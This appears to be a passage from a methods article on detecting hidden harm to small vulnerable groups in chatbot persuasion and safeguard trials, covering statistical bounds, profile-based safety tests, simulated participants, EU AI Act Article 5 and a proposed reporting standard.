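Even if one in seven members of the group would have a serious event under this treatment, a trial of this size would have a 5 per cent chance of recording none.

Drug safety researchers approximate the limit as 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age bands. The table uses the exact formula.

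| Treated members, none with an event | Highest rate still plausible | Size of trial if the group is 2% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

The upper limit for the whole treatment arm can't rule out a high rate of serious events in the small group. With no events among 1,000 treated people, the upper limit on the rate of serious events is 0.3 per cent. But if the small group made up 2 per cent of the arm, and 14 per cent of that group had a serious event while nobody else did, the overall rate would be only 0.28 per cent.

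The limit also assumes that the researchers would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. A persuasion trial that ends with a rating a few minutes after the conversation can't detect a crisis the following week. If one of the 20 people drops out and may have had an event, the limit rises from 14 to 22 per cent.

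### Bounds on the share harmed

Even an unlimited number of participants would not reveal how many people a treatment harms. Suppose that 10 per cent of users who see a warning send money to a scammer, compared with 12 per cent of users who don't see it. Let a be the percentage of users who would send money either way, h the percentage who would send it only with the warning, and r the percentage who would send it only without the warning. The trial then gives two equations:

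a + h = 10

a + r = 12

There are three unknowns, so many solutions fit. Since a must lie between 0 and 10, the share harmed, h, can also be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. These are the two extremes:

| | Send money either way | Harmed by the warning | Rescued by the warning | Never send money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 10% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| Most harm | 0% | 10% | 12% | 78% |

A trial would produce the same results in both cases. In the second case, everyone who lost money after seeing the warning would have kept it if they hadn't seen the warning.

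Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the general formula. If the bad outcome has rate p₁ with the treatment and p₀ without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Without more information, no analysis of the same trial can narrow this range. An analyst could get a single figure by assuming that the warning never harms anyone, but whether it does is what the analyst is trying to find out.

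Moderators can narrow the range, because an analyst can calculate the bounds within each group and then average them. Suppose the same trial recorded loneliness:

| Group | Share of users | Bad outcome with warning | Bad outcome without | Share harmed, lowest | Share harmed, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| All users | 100% | 10% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

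Ignoring sampling error, we now know that the warning harmed at least 2 per cent of users. The upper limit on the share harmed hasn't changed, and it seldom will when bad outcomes are uncommon. Within a group, that limit equals the rate of bad outcomes with the warning, unless the rates with and without the warning add up to more than 100 per cent. Splitting users by a moderator is therefore much more useful for revealing harm than for ruling it out.

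### The worst-affected users and the spread of outcomes

For ratings, a similar approach is to ask how the worst-affected users fare on average. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, adapts a measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which here means the average effect among a chosen share of people with the worst effects. In the opening example, the worst-affected 5 per cent are the 3 per cent who lose 20 points and another 2 per cent who gain 2, so their average is

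(3 × (−20) + 2 × 2)/5 = −11.2

Researchers can't observe individual effects, so they have to use the average effects of groups that share measured characteristics. Suppose that all of the harmed users are among the 20 per cent who live alone. The average effect in that group is

0.15 × (−20) + 0.85 × 2 = −1.3

The researchers would then estimate the average for the worst-affected 5 per cent at −1.3 points, when the true average is −11.2. Kallus proves that this kind of error can only make the effect on the worst-affected people look better than it is, because averaging within groups mixes them with others who did better. A clearly negative figure is therefore good evidence of harm, but a positive one is weak evidence of safety. Kallus applied the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of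 the population.

There is also a limit on how bad the true figure could be, but it is often too loose to be useful. If ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points in both arms and the measured characteristics explain no differences in effect, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth could be up to 72 points worse than the average effect on everyone.

A warning that moved everyone's rating by the same amount would leave the standard deviation unchanged, so a real change in the spread of ratings shows that the effect varied. It does not show that anyone was worse off, because a warning that prevented 1 point of persuasion in some people and 10 in others could also widen the spread.

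The spread of ratings can also stay the same when users respond differently to a warning. Suppose half of the users would finish at 40 without a warning and the other half at 60, and the warning raises the first half by 20 points and lowers the second half by 20. Both arms would then have the same average and the same spread. Comparing the lowest tenth of ratings in each arm doesn't show how the warning affected any particular tenth of users either, because the two tenths may contain different kinds of people.

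The relationship between spread and individual effects is

variance of effects = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the two arms and ρ is the correlation between the ratings that the same person would give with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe ρ. If both standard deviations are 12, the effects have a standard deviation of 0 when ρ is 1, 3.8 when it is 0.95 and 12 when it is 0.5. Some of that variation would just be noise in people's answers.

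In the opening example, individual effects have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. If the harm were unrelated to the ratings people would otherwise give, the standard deviation of ratings in the warned arm would rise from 12 to 12.6. A trial of 2,000 people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting that increase.

### Tests with described users

Another way to look for hidden harm is to describe vulnerable users and check how safe a chatbot's answers would be for them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three leading chatbots to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The chatbots did not see the profiles. A rater scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for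 a generic user and then for the person in the profile.

Once the rater knew the person's situation, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability profiles, but stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for low-vulnerability profiles. Scoring answers only for a generic user would have hidden this drop.

The rater was an AI model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not check its scores against expert judgements. It may have marked down almost any answer to someone in serious trouble. Kempermann and colleagues advise caution about the size of the drop but consider its direction robust, because scores fell with all three chatbots and on both topics.

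Users could volunteer the missing information, so the researchers also added up to five facts about the user to each question. This raised the score for high-vulnerability profiles to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues found that giving models a structured profile raised scores more, from 2.8 to 4.0 on a five-point scale.

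Chatbots may also protect some people better than others. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for eating disorders by giving three open-weight models 97 questions from an online support forum. The researchers asked each question alone and with 16 short user biographies that varied in race, gender and body mass index (BMI). An AI judge scored the answers for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered eating, and the researchers combined these into one score from 0 to 100.

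For two of the models, answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than answers to users with a high BMI. For the third, the gap was 25 points. Women received safer answers than men, and White users received safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below 5 points. Mentioning an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women.

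The evidence for these gaps is weaker than the evidence that the models gave unsafe answers. A clinician checked the judge's scores for 30 of the questions and agreed with 74 per cent of its labels, but saw only answers the models gave without a biography. The judge was given the biographies when it scored the other answers, so part of the BMI gap could come from the judge applying a different standard to heavier users. Having clinicians score the same answers with and without the biographies would help show whether it did.

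All of these tests measure a model's response, not its effect on a person. A user may ignore an answer that scores 3 but be distressed by one that scores 6. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, adds that simulated tests can miss harm that develops as a chatbot adapts to a user over time, and that two people in the same demographic group may experience the same answer differently.

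Profile tests still let developers find and fix bad answers without exposing anyone to harm. If a model gives a weight-loss plan to someone who says they are relapsing into anorexia, its developer doesn't need a trial to know that the answer should change.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers ask a language model to play the user, then measure how far the simulated person's views move. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared three groups in an experiment on climate persuasion: about 1,200 real Americans, a similar number of simulations based on those people, and 1,200 simulations of invented people. All of them read a persuasive statement or talked to a chatbot.

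The real participants' beliefs barely changed. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the simulated participants ended about 7.5 points higher than the real ones on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, and the invented ones ended about 11.1 points higher. An evaluator who relied on the simulations would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's influence.

Reproducing the differences between people matters even more when simulations are used to find vulnerable users. A simulation that exaggerated every effect by the same amount could still rank groups correctly. But a model playing a lonely person may follow the stereotype that lonely people are easy to influence. Before using simulations to choose whom to protect, researchers should check that the simulations reproduce a subgroup difference found in a randomised trial with real people.

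### Protecting everyone, some people or those who ask

If a safeguard may affect people differently, someone has to decide who gets it. In the loneliness example, showing the warning to everyone lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 12 to 10 per cent. Showing it only to people who aren't lonely lowers the rate to 8 per cent and reduces the maximum share of users the warning could harm from 10 to 4 per cent. Kallus shows that even the best rule based on measured characteristics usually can't rule out harm to some of the people it covers.

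The aim is usually to reach the people who need protection. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 300 are vulnerable to a persuasive chatbot. A strict safeguard would protect them fully but annoy everyone else. A screening tool identifies 80 per cent of vulnerable users but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If the safeguard is optional, 30 per cent of vulnerable users turn it on.

Let the nuisance to one user who doesn't need the safeguard count as a cost of 1. The best policy then depends on the cost of leaving one vulnerable user unprotected:

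| Who gets the safeguard | Vulnerable users missed | Others given it needlessly | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | If a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 0 | 600 | 6,000 | 150,000 |
| People who turn it on | 210 | 0 | 420 | 4,200 | 105,000 |
| People the tool flags | 60 | 970 | 1,090 | 2,170 | 30,970 |
| Everyone | 0 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,700 |

The table assumes that people who choose to turn the safeguard on don't mind it. An optional safeguard is best when a miss does little harm, and targeting is best when a miss does about 6 to 146 times as much harm as a needless safeguard. Above that, protecting everyone is best. If the harm is a lost £10, targeting may make sense, but if it is a suicide attempt, the 60 missed users matter far more than the annoyance to 9,700 others.

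If the tool gives each user a probability p of being vulnerable, the service should protect anyone for whom

p > cost of a needless safeguard / (cost of a needless safeguard + cost of a miss)

If failing to protect a vulnerable user does 20 times as much harm as applying a needless safeguard, a safeguard is justified once the probability that a user is vulnerable exceeds about 5 per cent. A service that waited until that probability exceeded 50 per cent would protect far too few people.

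Targeting compares less favourably if being singled out is worse than seeing a safeguard that everyone sees. Of the 1,210 people the tool flags, only 240 are vulnerable, so about four in five flags are wrong. If each wrong flag is given a weight of 3 instead of 1 and each miss a weight of 20, the weighted total for targeting is 4,110, barely less than the 4,200 for an optional safeguard.

Letting users choose whether to have a safeguard respects their judgement but relies on vulnerable people recognising that they need help. As with verification tools, the people who accept may already be cautious. A service can instead turn the safeguard on by default and let people turn it off, which protects users who never open the settings. It can also give everyone a mild safeguard and offer a stronger one to people who seem to be at risk. Each of these is a different treatment, so researchers should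 test each policy as a whole, including who opts out.

### Privacy, stigma and misuse

Targeted protection requires information that many people would rather not share. To learn whether someone is lonely, in debt or recovering from an eating disorder, a chatbot must ask, infer it from conversations or get the information elsewhere. Asking can be fairly quick, as a system by Wu and colleagues asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and improved safety scores by up to 31.6 per cent. But each answer creates a record that could leak or be used for another purpose.

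Cha argues that personalised protection can require marginalised users to give up more privacy and do more work to explain what harms them. The eating-disorder study suggests how this could happen. A thin woman may receive a careful answer without mentioning her health, while a heavier man may have to disclose a diagnosis to get similar protection.

Labelling users can also harm them. A user who learns that a company has classified them as easily manipulated may feel insulted or trust their own judgement less, and other people may treat them differently if they find out. Wang and colleagues say developers should use their results to improve protection, not to profile users or infer diagnoses from demographic characteristics.

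A model that predicts which users need protection from persuasion can also be used to target them. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that the signals that help an assistant give better advice can also help it find where a user is vulnerable. A fraudster who contacted the 1,210 flagged users would reach a vulnerable person about one time in five, compared with one in 33 when contacting users at random.

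Researchers can still publish subgroup findings. A manipulator learns little from the finding that people with high trust in AI are easier to persuade, while the public and regulators can use it. A trained model that scores individuals is more dangerous, so researchers can publish average effects for groups and give only approved auditors access to the model. Developers can reduce the risk further by having the chatbot respond to signs of distress within a conversation, without storing a vulnerability score.

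Data protection law affects research on vulnerable users as well as targeting them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for some data processing that detects bias. Checking whether a safeguard fails one group seems closer to detecting bias than keeping a permanent list of vulnerable users does.

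### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

EU law already bans some uses of such a list. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

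The ban covers only some of the traits that might make someone persuadable. According to DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines define vulnerability broadly, to include cognitive and emotional susceptibility, but the text ties the vulnerability to age, disability or social or economic situation. That easily covers exploiting a child's inexperience or a debtor's desperation, but probably not exploiting high trust in AI, unless that trust stems from one of the listed causes. Ordinary persuasion also falls outside the ban, because the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

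Article 5(1)(a) may cover some of the remaining cases. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whatever makes the person vulnerable. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* says that authorities should normally consider the effect on an "average" individual within the targeted group. Authorities may look at specific individuals instead when the average is a poor guide, for example because the manipulation is personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. A company therefore can't rely on a harmless average result if its chatbot seriously harms a few people through such manipulation.

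Neither ban requires intent. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous exercise. It could fall under Article 5(1)(a) even if its provider didn't intend that result. Authorities also consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. If a trial found harm in a small group, the provider would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This may discourage companies from checking for such harm, which is a good reason for regulators to require subgroup results.

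Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but there is little evidence of how authorities will apply them. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of any of the Article 5 prohibitions. The Commission's guidelines are also non-binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

### When an average is enough

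There is a good case for relying on averages when effects are similar across users. Coppock's research on political persuasion and most of the AI trials so far suggest that broad groups move in the same direction. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points on average and individual effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 95 per cent of users move by between 6 and 14 points. Dividing them into groups would add little and could do harm, because a false subgroup finding might lead a company to withdraw a warning from people it helps.

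The evidence that effects are similar across people comes from studies of attitudes in large groups. A scale of agreement with a policy provides almost no evidence about whether a conversation leads one person in 1,000 to stop taking their medication, and there is no reason to expect that outcome to follow the same pattern. Averages are therefore a reasonable guide to common, mild effects, but researchers have to look for rare, severe harm directly.

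Part of the disagreement is ethical. In the opening example, the average is a correct summary if we accept that 2 points of extra protection for each of ten people make up for 20 points of harm to one. Someone who gives each lost point w times the weight of a gained one would calculate

1.94 − 0.6w

which becomes negative when w is above about 3.2. Researchers can't settle the right value of w with more data, but they can report the gains and losses separately so that others can apply their own.

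To look directly for harm to a small group, researchers need to decide in advance which events count as serious, follow people for long enough and recruit many more members of the group. A large chatbot service could do this by introducing a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. If the safeguard raised the rate of a serious event in the group from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, researchers would need about 23,500 group members in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If the group makes up 2 per cent of users, the trial would need about 2.4 million users in total, which is far more than any survey panel could recruit but feasible for a major service.

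If the harm could be fatal, a company shouldn't wait for a statistically significant result. Reports from users, families and clinicians can reveal a problem before a trial can. They don't show how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it, but a few detailed, similar reports are enough reason to pause a feature and investigate.

### A minimum reporting standard

Reports of persuasion and safeguard trials should include at least the following:

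1. The average effect with its interval, and the rate of every yes-or-no outcome in each arm.
2. The groups of concern that the researchers named in advance, with the number of members and the dropout in each arm.
3. The effect and interval in each of those groups, whether or not the result is significant, and the smallest harm that the trial could reliably have detected there.
4. The serious events that the researchers looked for, how they looked and for how long. If they found none in a group, they should give the highest rate that is still plausible.
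5. The lowest and highest possible share of people harmed, for each important yes-or-no outcome.
6. The standard deviation of ratings in each arm.
7. The kinds of people whom the trial excluded or could not reach.
8. For tests with described or simulated users, who or what scored the responses, whether experts checked the scores, and a plain statement that the test did not measure effects on people.
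9. Who can obtain any data or model that identifies susceptible individuals.

Researchers could report most of this in one paragraph. For the invented warning, they could write that it prevented 1.3 points of persuasion on average (interval 0.3 to 2.4). Among 40 people with a recent mental health crisis, it appeared to add 1 point, but the interval runs from 8 points added to 6 points prevented, and the trial could reliably detect only harm of about 11 points or more. None of the 20 people in this group who saw the warning had another crisis within four weeks, but the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.
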